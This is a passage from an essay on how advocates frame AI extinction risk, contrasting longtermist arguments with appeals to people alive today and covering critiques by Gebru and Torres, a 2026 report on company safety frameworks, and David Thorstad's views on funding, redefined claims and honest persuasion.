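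Another of their objections applies even more to the new framing. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a campaign against it can seem politically neutral while drawing attention away from harder disputes about justice and corporate power. *Big bang, low bar* asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since responsible regulation has to deal with both. This answers the objection only in part, because legislators still have to decide which to deal with first.

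*Whose Safety?* (2026) applies Gebru and Torres's argument to AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers that would make a company act. It describes harms to Black and other marginalised people as "architecturally absent" from the rules that decide when a company must act. Removing every reference to the far future wouldn't answer this complaint, because a company can protect the survival of everyone alive today and still ignore discrimination against some of them.

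The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of longtermism, said on the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that he thought people worried about extinction had captured the term "AI safety", making it harder to get money and attention for other dangers, such as military uses of AI. He has taken many grants from longtermist sources, including one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, while writing a book against longtermism, which suggests that such money does not always buy agreement. But he thought the money was one reason so many academics entered the field.

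Thorstad also noted that longtermists usually need to assume that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. The present-generation argument doesn't need this assumption. If the risk were 20% in every century, humanity would last only about five centuries on average. At ten billion lives per century, that is 50 billion, far fewer than 10<sup>14</sup>. An advocate who doubts that the risk will fall so far has an honest reason, apart from public relations, to talk about people alive today.

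He did accuse some of his opponents of changing their claim while keeping its name. The "singularity hypothesis" originally meant that machine intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeded human intelligence. After he criticised it, some people defended a "weak" version without the accelerating growth and said they had never meant anything more. This is a clearer example of repackaging than most of the renamed funds, because the claim itself changed.

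Thorstad wanted advocates to use "the right kind of persuasion", which gives people time to think an issue through. If a speaker doesn't give them that time and turns out to be wrong, they are unlikely to notice. Even a sincere warning that "you and everyone you know" might die can leave listeners unable to judge it unless the speaker explains where the probability comes from.
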